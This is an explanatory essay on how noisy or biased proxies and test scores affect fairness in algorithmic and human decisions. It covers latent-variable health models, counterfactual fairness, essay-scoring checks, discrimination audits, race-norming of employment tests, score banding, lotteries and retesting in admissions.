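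The second equation applies to each of eight proxies, including costs, chronic conditions, blood pressure and measures of diabetes and kidney function. The coefficient λ_j measures how strongly proxy j reflects illness. The coefficient δ_j is the proxy's bias, the amount by which it differs between white and Black patients who are equally ill. The model assumes that the proxies are related only through θ and the other terms in the equations, so θ can be inferred from what the proxies have in common.

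To make the risk score fair, Boeschoten and colleagues estimated the model with race included and then predicted everyone's θ as if all patients were Black, so two patients with the same medical records get the same score. They compared three scores by checking whether Black and white patients with equal scores had the same number of chronic conditions. When costs were the label, Black patients had more conditions at the same score. Correcting the cost predictions for race narrowed the difference slightly. Predicting latent illness from all eight proxies nearly removed it, even with every δ_j set to zero.

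Allowing for bias in the cost proxy made the model fit significantly better but did not make the scores fairer. The estimated δ for costs was 0.198 on a logarithmic scale, or about 22%. Boeschoten and colleagues interpret this as higher spending on white patients who are equally ill, though a note to their table defines the sign in the opposite direction. The number of chronic conditions also had a large δ, which supports their warning about relying on a single replacement label.

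The improvement over the cost score is less impressive than it looks, because the number of chronic conditions is both the test and one of the eight proxies used to train the new score. Boeschoten and colleagues also estimated each proxy's bias by adding a group term for one proxy at a time, which treats the other seven as unbiased. If Black patients see doctors less often, they may have lower recorded costs and fewer diagnoses, and this shared bias would make them look healthier in the model than they are.

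Predicting as if everyone were Black can also disadvantage Black patients. If last year's records miss more illness in Black patients, then they are sicker than white patients with the same records. The term κG would capture this difference, but the fair score leaves it out, so Black patients would again have to be sicker to get the same score.

### Parameters that the data cannot fix

Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, deal with this problem by making the analyst state what she believes about the errors. In a Bayesian model, each unknown starts with a range of plausible values, called a prior, and the data then narrow the range where they can. One of their examples uses arrests as a proxy for crime. If x is how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood, then

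crime = βx + other causes

arrests = αx + γ × crime + noise.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives arrests a slope of α + βγ on policing. The data determine this sum but not β or γ. Suppose the slope is 0.3 and γ is 0.4. Then β could be 0 and α could be 0.3, which would mean that heavier policing produces more arrests but is not associated with more crime. Or β could be 0.75 and α could be 0, which would mean that heavily policed neighbourhoods have more crime and the police treat everyone alike. Both versions fit the arrest records equally well, even if the records cover two periods.

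In simulations, Mikhaeil and colleagues gave their model priors centred on the true values of β and γ, and it predicted crime about as well as a regression trained on crime itself. When they gave it the wrong β, its errors again depended on the neighbourhood. They doubt that anyone could choose β well in practice, because nobody can measure how true crime rates relate to policing.

Their other example, predicting who has diabetes from records of who has been diagnosed, is more encouraging because outside evidence exists. In a study they cite, 29% of Americans with diabetes but no health insurance were undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. If 14 in every 100 people in each group have diabetes, doctors have diagnosed about 10 of the 14 among the uninsured and 12 of the 14 among the insured. An algorithm trained on diagnoses therefore underestimates everyone's risk, and underestimates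 uninsured people's risk more if it uses insurance as an input.

Mikhaeil and colleagues model a disease as being diagnosed once its severity passes a threshold, and they set a higher threshold for uninsured people to match those percentages. Checked against blood tests from the same survey, which showed who really had diabetes, the model's predictions were about as good as those of a regression trained on the test results. The share of people it classified correctly rose only from 85.8% to 86.2%, but its estimates of risk were much closer to the truth for both the insured and the uninsured. The thresholds could not have been set from the diagnoses alone, because they depended on testing people who had no diagnosis.

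### Knowledge in the law-school model

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different demographic group. Their main example predicts first-year grades at law school. It assumes that each applicant has an unobserved amount of knowledge, K, which affects her undergraduate grades, her score on the LSAT (the American law-school admission test) and her first-year grades. In simplified form, with sex left out because it enters in the same way as race, the model is

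undergraduate grades = b₁ + w₁K + r₁G + noise

LSAT score = b₂ + w₂K + r₂G + noise

first-year grades = b₃ + w₃K + r₃G + noise

K has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in every group.

The algorithm estimates K for each applicant and uses only that estimate to make its prediction. Changing an applicant's race in the model would change her grades and LSAT score but not K, so the prediction would stay the same.

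The guarantee depends on the assumption in the model's last line that knowledge is independent of race and sex. This assumption cannot be tested with the data. If average knowledge in group G were really lower by k, correcting the model would mean lowering every member's K by k and raising r₁, r₂ and r₃ by w₁k, w₂k and w₃k, and the predicted grades and scores would not change. By fixing the mean of K at zero in every group, the model attributes the entire difference between the groups' grades and scores to the r terms, which work like score bias. In Friedler and colleagues' terms, it assumes that "we're all equal".

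*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) describes a version without a common K, which makes the effect easier to see. It predicts each applicant's LSAT score and grades from race and sex, and then uses only the residuals, the amounts by which she did better or worse than predicted. For the two SAT applicants who scored 1300, the residuals would be 300 for the one whose group averages 1000 and 200 for the other. After shrinkage at a reliability of 0.8, these become 240 and 160. The first applicant is 80 points ahead, whereas Kelley's formula put her 20 points behind when we assumed no bias. (One of the reviewers whose comments NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, published with the 2017 paper asked whether its model did anything more than remove race and sex from the scores and combine what was left.)

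If race affects which schools people attend, and schools affect what people know, then an applicant of a different race would have had a different K. A prediction based on her actual K would fail the paper's own definition of fairness. Kusner and colleagues could avoid this by defining K as whatever part of ability race does not affect. The last line of the model would then be more plausible, but K would be closer to potential than to knowledge, and would be a less useful measure of whether a student is ready for her first-year courses.

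Because K has the same distribution in every group, a law school that admitted the top tenth on equally precise estimates of K would admit a tenth of each group. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues in its title that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are much the same in general. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disagrees. It also considers the concern that some applicants might do better on a less demanding course. It suggests that a school could first check which applicants are likely to cope, then rank those applicants by their counterfactually fair scores. That seems sensible, but the check requires an estimate of present ability, so the school would still have to decide how much of the gap in scores is bias.

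### Checking automated essay marks

Testing companies use algorithms to mark essays, and the labels for these algorithms are noisy marks from human readers. In the earlier example of a class, essay quality and marker noise both had a variance of 100, so the marks from two human readers would have a correlation of 0.5. Even if an algorithm gave every essay its true score, its scores would have a correlation of 0.71 with one reader's marks, and someone who expected an exact match would mistake the reader's noise for large errors by the algorithm.

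Researchers at ETS therefore compare the algorithm with an estimate of the true score, here the average mark that an essay would get from a great many readers. They don't need to know any essay's true score to do this. They have two people mark a sample of essays independently, and half the variance of the difference between the two marks gives the noise variance. Subtracting this from the algorithm's mean squared error against single human marks leaves its error against true scores. The proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE, is then

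PRMSE = 1 − (error against true scores) / (variance of true scores).

Suppose one algorithm has a mean squared error of 130 against markers whose noise variance is 100, and another has an error of 60 against better-trained markers whose noise variance is 20. The first predicts true scores more accurately, with an error of 30 and a PRMSE of 0.70, compared with 40 and 0.60 for the second, even though its error against the markers is more than twice as large. Similarly, if noisier markers happened to read one group's essays within a single exam, the algorithm would seem less accurate for that group even if it was not.

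This check removes noise, but not bias that all markers share. An algorithm that reproduces their penalty for an unfamiliar dialect will pass the check, because the true score includes that penalty.

Methods that use no human marks need a similar assumption. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) shows how researchers can replace trusted labels with a combination of three or more imperfect ones, for example from different language models. The labels' errors must be independent among texts with the same true label and the same observed features. Conditioning on features such as a text's difficulty makes this more plausible, because language models often make errors on the same difficult texts. It would not help if all the models had learned a prejudice that the recorded features did not capture.

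### Audits that control for a score

An auditor usually looks for discrimination by comparing people from different groups who have the same recorded qualifications. Suppose a college's readers do not discriminate and, after studying each application closely, give every applicant a rating exactly equal to her θ. The auditor sees only the ratings, SAT scores and groups, so he compares applicants with equal SAT scores. If the groups' mean SAT scores are 1000 and 1100 and the reliability is 0.8, he will find that the readers rate members of the lower-scoring group 20 points lower. This is the (1 − ρ) gap again, and it equals the weight that Khani and Liang's group-aware algorithm puts on group membership. The gap would remain if he had more applications, and he would become more certain of his mistaken conclusion that the readers discriminate.

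A biased score can have the opposite effect. Suppose a college uses the earlier test that takes 100 points off everyone in group B, and admits everyone who scores above 1200. An auditor who compares people with equal scores will find no difference in admission rates. But an applicant with θ = 1250 has a 71% chance of admission if she belongs to group A and a 29% chance if she belongs to B.

*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) gives an example from American law. Duke Power required workers to have a high-school diploma to transfer to better jobs. The rule treated Black and white workers with the same education identically, so an audit that controlled for education would have found no discrimination. The Supreme Court still ruled the requirement discriminatory, because fewer Black workers had diplomas and a diploma had no bearing on whether someone could do the jobs.

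### Direct and systemic discrimination

Bohren and colleagues distinguish three quantities. Direct discrimination is different treatment of people who look identical to the decision-maker apart from their group. Total discrimination is different treatment of people who are equally qualified. Systemic discrimination is the part of the total that would remain if the decision-maker used the same rule for both groups, so that

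total = direct + systemic.

In the college with the biased test, all the discrimination is systemic. A college that applied Kelley's formula to an unbiased test would discriminate directly, because it would treat applicants with equal scores differently. If it used a single cut-off instead, there would be no discrimination of any kind under these definitions, provided that "equally qualified" means having the same θ and the test is equally noisy for everyone.

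*Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* (2024) estimates total discrimination in earnings against Black Americans at $3,740 a year and direct discrimination at $2,230. The systemic part is therefore about $1,510.

The disparity a study measures depends on what the researcher means by equally qualified. Bohren and colleagues imagine three economists who study whether doctors recommend cancer screening equally often for Black and white patients. Their results differ, but each is correct for the comparison made. The first gives doctors identical files and finds that they recommend screening slightly less often for white patients. The second has patients tell identical stories to the nurse who prepares the file, and finds that doctors recommend screening slightly more often for white patients, because nurses describe white patients' histories in more serious language. The third compares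 patients with the same actual cancer status and finds a large difference in favour of white patients, because Black patients less often know whether their parents or grandparents had cancer.

To measure the systemic part, Bohren and colleagues propose an "iterated audit". They asked real hiring managers to rate three sets of résumés. Set A had white-sounding names, and set B had Black-sounding names with equally good work experience. Set C had Black-sounding names and less experience, to match the discrimination that an earlier study had found in entry-level hiring. The difference in ratings between A and C, which measures total discrimination, was about 0.2 standard deviations. The difference between A and B, which measures direct discrimination, was small and not significant, so nearly all the discrimination was systemic, although the researchers had told the managers about the earlier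 study and how they had created the gap in experience.

The managers may not have made a mistake. If experience teaches skills, workers in set C would be less productive at first, and a manager who wanted the best worker right away had reason to prefer set A. The researchers still count the difference as discrimination because they define qualification as what workers had to offer before the earlier round of hiring. In a later version of the paper, Bohren and colleagues report a field experiment in which discrimination built up in this way over several rounds of hiring. Employers discriminated more against inexperienced workers, which made it harder for those workers to get the experience that later employers rewarded.

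### Estimating the deserved decision

*Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (Zhang, Ying and Miao, 2026) treats the fair decision itself as the latent variable. This "desert decision" is the one a person deserves because of her actions, efforts or abilities. Recorded decisions are proxies for it, and their errors depend on the person's group.

The method needs three assumptions. First, people with the same relevant characteristics deserve the same decision on average, whatever their group. Second, nobody in the disadvantaged group gets an undeserved yes, and nobody in the advantaged group gets an undeserved no. Third, some recorded characteristic affects what people deserve but not how unfairly decision-makers treat them.

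Zhang and colleagues apply this to a well-known experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent employers 4,870 invented résumés with Black- or white-sounding names. The quality of the résumé is the extra characteristic. Let p be the share of résumés of a given quality that deserve a call back, let d be the share of deserving Black applicants whom employers ignore, and let f be the share of undeserving white applicants whom they call. Then

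Black call-back rate = p(1 − d)

white call-back rate = p + f(1 − p).

Low-quality and high-quality résumés each give two such equations, so there are four equations with four unknowns. Suppose employers call 15% of Black applicants with low-quality résumés and 30% of those with high-quality résumés, and that the rates for white applicants are 28% and 46%. The call rate for Black applicants doubles with a high-quality résumé, so high-quality résumés must deserve a call twice as often as low-quality ones. The rejection rate for white applicants falls from 72% to 54%, so high-quality résumés must be undeserving three quarters as often. Only deserved call rates of 20% and 40% meet both conditions, which makes d 25% and f 10%.

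In the real data, employers called back 9.65% of white applicants and 6.45% of Black applicants. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 1.61% of all decisions differed from the deserved one (95% interval 0.85% to 2.36%). Most of the errors were failures to call back deserving Black applicants, and the cases in one especially severe cluster were almost all applications for sales representative jobs. An ordinary algorithm trained on the recorded call-backs would have rejected 65% of the Black applicants whom the new method would call back.

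The estimate that 1.61% of decisions were wrong depends little on the latent variable. The call-back gap was 3.2 points, and half the résumés had Black-sounding names. If errors go in only one direction and names are assigned at random, the share of wrong decisions must be half the gap, or 1.6%, regardless of which applicants deserved a call. The differences in résumé quality help only to divide the errors between discrimination and favouritism and to identify the applicants who deserved a call.

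The second assumption therefore matters a lot. In simulations, Zhang and colleagues gave a yes to a tenth of the undeserving disadvantaged people and a no to a tenth of the deserving advantaged people. Their 95% intervals then contained the true value only about 84% of the time with 4,000 cases, slightly less often than with 2,000.

The first assumption is safe in this experiment because the names were random, but it would often fail in admissions. If the SAT is biased against a group, members of that group deserve admission more often than others with the same score. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the analyst specify how much the rates of deserved admission differ between groups, and they recommend repeating the analysis with several values.

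### A sensitivity analysis

In the example of the college whose readers rate applicants, groups A and B have mean scores of 1100 and 1000, and the scores have a reliability of 0.8. The readers also see transcripts and letters, so if they are fair, their ratings should equal θ on average in both groups. This time, the auditor finds that they rate members of B 12 points lower than members of A with the same score. He might conclude that the college discriminates against B.

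Suppose the test takes u points off the score of everyone in B. Among people with equal scores, members of B then have a θ that is higher by u − 20 on average, because bias hides u points of their ability and shrinkage takes off 20. If g is the observed difference in ratings (here −12), the penalty that B suffers is

penalty = u − (1 − ρ)D − g = u − 20 + 12 = u − 8,

where D is the gap of 100 points between the mean scores. This is the earlier equation for biased college grades, with the readers in place of the lecturers.

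| Assumed test bias against B (u) | Fair difference in ratings, B minus A | Observed difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 (the test favours B) | −40 | −12 | Readers favour B by 28 points |
| 0 | −20 | −12 | Readers favour B by 8 points |
| 8 | −12 | −12 | No discrimination |
| 20 | 0 | −12 | Readers penalize B by 12 points |
| 40 | +20 | −12 | Readers penalize B by 32 points |

If u is more than 8, the auditor was right that the readers penalize B. The penalty equals the observed 12 points only if u is 20, because bias and shrinkage cancel at that value. If the test is unbiased, the readers slightly favor B.

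If the test's reliability is 0.9 instead of 0.8, shrinkage removes only 10 points, and the readers penalize B by 2 points even if the test is unbiased. The auditor could measure the reliability by having some applicants take the test twice. He also has to allow for chance. If the observed difference has a standard error of 5 points, any u between about −2 and 18 is compatible with fair readers. A larger sample would narrow this range around 8 but could not show what the true u is, or whether it falls within the range.

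Evidence about u has to come from elsewhere. An auditor who accepted Walton and Spencer's estimate of stereotype threat would set u at 36 and find a penalty of 28 points. An auditor who used the average of the two large replications, which tested girls and women in mathematics, would set u at about 6 and find that the readers favour B by 2 points.

The definition of θ can matter more than either choice. Suppose the test measures present ability without bias, but worse schools have lowered the ability of everyone in B by 60 points. The readers favour B by 8 points if θ is present ability, but penalize B by 52 points if θ is the ability applicants would have had at better schools.

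## Decision rules that allow for error in scores

A college has to decide whom to admit even when the size of a test's bias is unknown, whereas an auditor can leave that question open. Even if everyone agreed that the test was unbiased, its scores would still be noisy, and a college could handle that noise in several quite different ways.

### Separate cut-offs

Take the two groups with means of 1000 and 1100 again, with a reliability of 0.8 and a cut-off of 1200 for the higher-scoring group. In that group, a person who just passes has an expected θ of 1180, and someone with a θ of 1250 has a 71% chance of passing. The college could choose any of these cut-offs for the other group:

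| Cut-off for the lower-scoring group | What it makes equal across groups | Expected θ at the cut-off | Chance of passing with θ = 1250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1225 | Expected θ at the cut-off | 1180 | 61% |
| 1200 | Score required | 1160 | 71% |
| 1186 | Sensitivity | 1149 | 76% |
| 1100 | Admission rate | 1080 | 95% |

A college whose only goal was to admit the most able class possible would follow Kelley's formula and set the cut-off at 1225, while one that wanted to reject the same share of qualified people in both groups would set it at 1186. Both could say they were allowing for error in the scores, but they would move the cut-off in opposite directions.

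### The Employment Service's aptitude test

In the 1980s the US Employment Service, which helps states refer job seekers to employers, used a rule equivalent to the one in the bottom row. Black applicants scored on average about one standard deviation below white applicants on its General Aptitude Test Battery. The Service therefore converted each score into a percentile within the applicant's own group (black, Hispanic or other) and referred people in order of percentile. For one family of jobs, a raw score of 283 from a black applicant and 327 from a white applicant both became a percentile score of 70.

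The Justice Department threatened to sue, and in 1986 the two agencies agreed to wait for the conclusions of a National Academy of Sciences committee. The committee's 1989 report supported adjusted scores, and its chapter *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* gives the argument. The committee estimated that the test had a correlation of only about 0.3 with job performance. Many people who fail such a test would have done the job well, and good workers from a lower-scoring group are more likely to fail it.

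The psychologist Gottfredson (1994), in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, attacked this argument using the committee's own example, a study of 91 white and 45 black carpenters already in work. The last column shows her simulation of what would happen if the scores of the black carpenters were raised enough to meet the committee's standard:

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters | Black carpenters, adjusted scores |
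|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers who fail the test | 11 of 71 (15%) | 8 of 16 (50%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Poor workers who pass the test | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 29 (17%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Poor workers among those who pass | 9 of 69 (13%) | 5 of 13 (38%) | 17 of 31 (55%) |

The committee emphasized the first row, where the unadjusted test looks unfair to black workers. On the measure in the last row, the same test already favoured them, and the adjustment makes that difference larger. The theorem of Borsboom and colleagues would lead us to expect these conflicts between error rates, here with supervisors' ratings in place of θ.

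The committee also described an adjustment that depends on the quality of the test. Measure scores and performance in standard deviations, let r be their correlation, and suppose that one line predicts performance for both groups. Then among people in group g whose performance is Y,

average score = rY + (1 − r²)μ_g.

If the groups' mean scores differ by m, equally good workers from the two groups differ by (1 − r²)m in their average scores. Adding that amount to the lower-scoring group's scores removes this difference. With r at 0.3, the adjustment is 91% of the gap in means, so it is nearly the same as using percentiles within each group. The adjustment would be zero for a test that predicted perfectly (r = 1).

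Whether those points correct an error depends on what θ is. If θ is job performance, the test underrates black workers relative to equally good white workers, presumably because it leaves out other things that make someone good at the job. If θ is the skills the test measures, the test may be unbiased. Noisy ratings would also create such a gap, as in Birnbaum's reversed regression. The committee had corrected its estimate of r for noise in the ratings, but Gottfredson and other critics thought the correction was too small. At a correlation of 0.5, the adjustment would be 75% of the gap.

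The loss in performance was modest. The committee calculated that a raw-score cutoff referring the top 20% of the majority group would refer only 4% of the minority group. Using percentiles within each group would refer 20% of both, while lowering the correlation between scores and performance from 0.22 to 0.20. If the test slightly overpredicted black workers' performance, as some of the data suggested, the correlation would fall from 0.23 to 0.18. The committee thought such losses trivial when an employer hires one applicant in three, but larger when there are ten or twenty applicants for each job.

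Gottfredson objected that low scorers of every race can be wrongly rejected, but only some of them would get extra points. The points would also most often help the higher scorers in the minority group, since employers choose from the top down. She accused the committee of presenting a political preference as science. I think she was right that the error rates alone could not justify the adjustment. The committee did state its further premise that a test's shortcomings should not fall more heavily on groups already burdened by discrimination. This moral claim is reasonable, but a person could accept all the committee's statistics and still reject it.

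As a compromise, the committee suggested that the Service refer everyone who qualified under either ranking. In its example, an employer who asked for four candidates would get six. This avoids removing anyone from the list, but the employer still has only two jobs to fill.

### The legal bar

Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, employers may not adjust scores on employment tests, "use different cutoff scores", or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*, 2011).

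The ban applies whatever the reason for the adjustment. In *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago*, the appeals judge Posner (2001) considered it forbidden for an employer to add 10 points to every black applicant's score even in the belief that black workers perform as well as white workers who score 10 points higher. So an employer who somehow knew that a test understated one group's scores by 10 points would have to change the test, because it could not add the points back. The ban's wording also seems to rule out using Kelley's formula with race or sex as the group, although the formula would raise the cut-off for a lower-scoring group, whereas the Employment Service had lowered it.

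College admissions follow different rules. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. According to SCOTUSblog, Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that admissions are "zero-sum", so favouring some applicants because of race disadvantages others. By this reasoning, a college could not shrink scores towards racial averages either. Colleges may still consider how an applicant's background might affect her broader characteristics.

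The limits of that permission are now in dispute. In August 2026 the Justice Department accused Duke University's law school of using essays and first-generation status as stand-ins for race, according to AP's *Justice Department says Duke Law School illegally considered race in admissions* (2026). The department found that Black and Hispanic applicants were much more likely to be admitted than white and Asian applicants with the same academic credentials. In November, the Justice and Education Departments withdrew seven civil-rights guidance documents, including advice on race-conscious admissions, according to The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026).

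The Duke comparison controls for a score, so it has the same weakness as the audits described earlier. Noise in the score does not provide a defence for the law school, though, because shrinkage toward group means gives applicants from a group with a lower mean lower estimates than other applicants with the same score. A defence would have to use another argument, such as bias in the test or strengths that the credentials do not record.

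### Treating people as individuals

Kelley's formula can raise the average ability of a class, but it does so by treating two people with the same score differently. People often object that this fails to treat them as individuals, though philosophers have found it hard to say what treating someone as an individual means.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *We Are All Different* (2011), argues that treating someone as an individual cannot mean avoiding statistical evidence, because nearly all evidence about people is statistical. Maya's SAT score is informative only because of how other people with similar scores have done. On his account, a decision-maker treats someone as an individual by using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, which can include information about groups. A college that applied Kelley's formula would meet this standard, while one that deliberately ignored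 group means might not.

In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), Benjamin Eidelson explains treating someone as an individual in terms of respect for her autonomy. On his account, the decision-maker must give reasonable weight to available, relevant evidence of how the person has used her autonomy to shape her life, and any judgments about her choices must not disparage her capacity to make them for herself.

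Eidelson's account explains the complaint better, because an applicant's score partly reflects the work she chose to do, while her group's average does not. Even on this account, Kelley's formula may well be reasonable at a reliability of 0.8, since it puts four fifths of the weight on her own score. The method behind England's 2020 grades was much worse by this standard, because it gave almost no weight to Leila's own recent work.

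On either account, shrinking an applicant's score towards the average of her school raises the same question as shrinking it towards the average of her race. Someone who thinks that only the second is wrong needs another reason, such as the history of racial discrimination or the harm of adding to an existing disadvantage.

The complaint also applies to adjusted cut-offs, since they too treat equal scores differently. People often accept one practice and reject the other, usually depending on whom it helps. Shrinkage usually counts against members of a lower-scoring group, while adjusted cut-offs favour them. The fact that scores are noisy does not by itself support either practice. The argument for shrinkage is accuracy, and the argument for adjusted cut-offs is concern about who bears the errors.

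### Banding

Employers can avoid group averages by treating scores within a margin of error as tied. Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg (1998), in *A New Procedure for Computing Equivalence Bands in Personnel Selection*, give the usual width of such a band as

C × SD(X) × √(1 − ρ) × √2,

where C is 1.96 for a 95% confidence level. SD(X) × √(1 − ρ) is the standard error of measurement, and the √2 is there because both scores contain noise.

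For the older SAT, with a standard error of 41 points, the band is 1.96 × 41 × √2, or about 114 points wide. If the best applicant scored 1500, everyone with 1390 or more would count as tied with her. The employer or college could then choose among them on other grounds. *The controversy over score banding in personnel selection* (Campion, Outtz and colleagues, 2001) discusses the most disputed version, in which those grounds include criteria likely to make the workforce more diverse.

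A difference too small to pass a significance test can still be informative. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 200. If we randomly pick one person who scored 1500 and one who scored 1390, there is about a 97% chance that the first is more able. For a difference of 10 points, the chance is about 57%. Yet the band treats 1500 and 1390 as equivalent while separating 1390 from 1380.

Frank Schmidt argued in 1991 that this inconsistency made every banding procedure "fatally flawed logically". *Evaluating the Logical Critique of Banding* accepts the inconsistency but replies that many ordinary measurement and decision systems share it, including any pass mark. This seems a fair answer to the charge of illogicality, but banding still discards information.

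Aguinis and colleagues raise a different problem, that people tied on the test may not be tied in job performance. They propose calculating the band for performance ratings and using the prediction line to find the matching range of test scores. In their example, an interview is scored out of 5, and everyone with 4.19 or more is tied. At the same confidence level, the usual formula would have given a band about a third as wide.

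The bands can be very wide. If the correlation between test and performance is 0.3 and the ratings have a reliability of 0.6, the band is three standard deviations wide, and an applicant well below average could be tied with the best. The bands also widen as supervisors' ratings get noisier, which is odd, because noise in the ratings does not make two applicants more alike.

Banding does little for a lower-scoring group unless the choice within the band favours its members. Posner, ruling on promotions in the Chicago fire department, compared banding to replacing number grades with letter grades. He held that it was not race-norming in itself, but would be if an employer adopted it to make lower black scores seem higher. The psychologist Kevin Murphy, whose view is summarized in Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, thinks an employer who wants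 diversity would probably do better to make it one of the selection criteria. That is more honest, though it may be harder to defend in court in the United States.

### Lotteries

A college that regards several applicants as nearly equal could choose among them by lottery. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) defend such lotteries for decisions made with algorithms in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. They start from the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness requires satisfying people's claims to a scarce good in proportion to the strength of those claims. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a donated kidney and another has a 49% chance, always giving the kidney to the first leaves the second with no chance of receiving it, although her claim is almost as strong. A weighted lottery would give both patients a chance of receiving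 it, with a slightly higher chance for the first.

Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery could also let a very weak claim beat a very strong one, for example when one person has a 1% chance of survival and the other has a 99% chance. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest a partial lottery, which gives some places to the strongest candidates outright and draws lots only among those near the cut-off.

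A lottery near the cut-off can select people almost as well as strict ranking by score. Suppose a college admits a tenth of its applicants, whose scores have a mean of 1100, a standard deviation of 200 and a reliability of 0.8. It could admit the top 5%, who scored above 1429, and fill the remaining places by drawing lots among the next 10%, who scored between 1307 and 1429. Under the normal model, the average θ of the class would be only 12 points lower than if the college admitted the top 10%. Jain and colleagues found a similarly small difference in Swiss data on unemployed people. When they gave help to the quarter with the highest predicted risk, 63.3% of those chosen remained out of work for at least a year. Allocating half the places by a lottery near the cut-off reduced this by 0.8 percentage points.

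Lotteries that cover a wide range of scores are much worse. Before it adopted percentiles, the Employment Service referred people at random from those above a minimum score. The Academy's committee calculated that this method would reduce the correlation with performance from 0.22 to 0.13 or 0.09, depending on the minimum, and would not increase minority referrals much.

A lottery seems unnecessary when only one college uses a noisy test. Noise already gives an applicant whose θ is exactly at the cut-off a 50% chance of admission, and abler applicants a better one, so drawing lots only adds more noise. The case for a lottery is stronger when many colleges use the same score, because they then reject the same unlucky applicants, and separate lotteries would give those people a second chance. In simulations by Jain and colleagues with three or more decision-makers, a partial lottery that reduced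 the quality of selection by about 2 percentage points cut the share of people whom everyone rejected by more than a fifth.

They also propose using the lottery where the algorithm's predictions are uncertain. They retrained a model 11 times on different samples of the data, gave places to people whom all 11 versions ranked in the top quarter, and drew lots for the remaining places, weighting each person's chance by how many versions ranked them that high. With one type of model, this allocated about a third of the places by lot and reduced performance by only 0.2 percentage points. But disagreement between versions measures only how much the predictions depend on the training sample. If unfamiliar notation lowers Maya's score by 40 points, all 11 versions will use the same low score and may all rank her below the top quarter.

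Jain and colleagues do not recommend lotteries for every decision. Drawing lots would be unjust in a criminal court, which should decide whether each defendant is guilty.

### More measurement

A college can reduce the noise itself by giving both groups two equivalent tests and averaging the scores, which raises the reliability from 0.8 to 0.89. Someone with a θ of 1250 then has a 79% chance of passing a cut-off of 1200, up from 71%, and someone with a θ of 1150 has a 21% chance, down from 29%. The difference in expected θ between the two applicants who scored 1300 falls from 20 points to 11. This approach treats nobody differently because of their group. Any bias common to both tests remains, and the second test adds to the cost. Retesting only people near the cut-off, as in the dog bone method, would cost less.

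The benefit depends on how the college uses the two results. Many American colleges consider only an applicant's best score. If the noise has a standard error of 41 points, the better of two SAT totals is about 23 points too high on average, even if the student has learned nothing in between. Some colleges combine the best result from each section, which would raise the average error to about 33 points if the sections are equally noisy. Using the best score therefore biases scores in favour of applicants who take the test more often.

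*Best vs. All* (Kannan, Niu and colleagues, 2021) reports that 49% of white and Asian students retook the ACT, compared with 34% of Hispanic students. The rates were 62% for students with a parent educated beyond a bachelor's degree and 36% for those whose parents had not attended college. If every retake added 23 points, the gap in retake rates by parental education would produce an average bias of about 6 points between those two groups. Between two individual applicants, only one of whom retook the test, the bias could be the full 23 points.

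Kannan and colleagues model students who are either strong or weak and a test that is right with probability α. Some students can take it once and others twice. If α is 0.8, a strong student passes 80% of the time with one attempt and 96% of the time with the better of two. For a weak student, the figures are 20% and 36%. Suppose 40% of students are strong and half of each group can take the test twice. If everyone whose best score is a pass is admitted, 68% of those admitted are strong.

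The college could instead require students to report every score. Kannan and colleagues prove that, under a range of conditions that includes this example, the college will then admit students based on their first score alone. Being able to afford a second attempt then changes neither a strong student's chance of admission nor a weak student's, and 73% of those admitted are strong. A second attempt could provide more information, but the second score adds nothing because students decide whether to retake the test based on how the college will interpret the result.

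The model leaves out students who learn between attempts or who were ill on the first day, and it assumes that nobody can hide a score. If everyone had to take two tests, averaging the scores would be better than ignoring the second. Georgetown's dean of admissions imagined an applicant who scored 600 to 650 on four attempts and 750 on a fifth. Her average of about 650 would also be a better estimate than her best score.

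### Whether readers respond to the score

All these rules work only if changing a score changes the decision, and it may not at colleges where people read whole applications. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this during an admissions cycle at a highly selective, test-optional American university. Admissions officers saw an algorithmic score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications.

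The researchers trained two models in the same way, one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73% of applicants, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.75. Officers saw one model's score for each applicant, chosen at random. Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the effect could easily be zero. The effect also did not grow consistently as the gap between the two scores widened.

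Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw had little effect on their decisions. The result rules out an effect much above one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so an effect of one percentage point would still raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

The experiment cannot show whether the officers ignored the scores or used them but discounted small differences. If they ignored the scores, a college could spend a lot on more precise ones without changing whom it admits. The officers may also have had good reason to discount these scores, since the models predicted whom the university would have admitted in earlier years, not how well applicants would do there.
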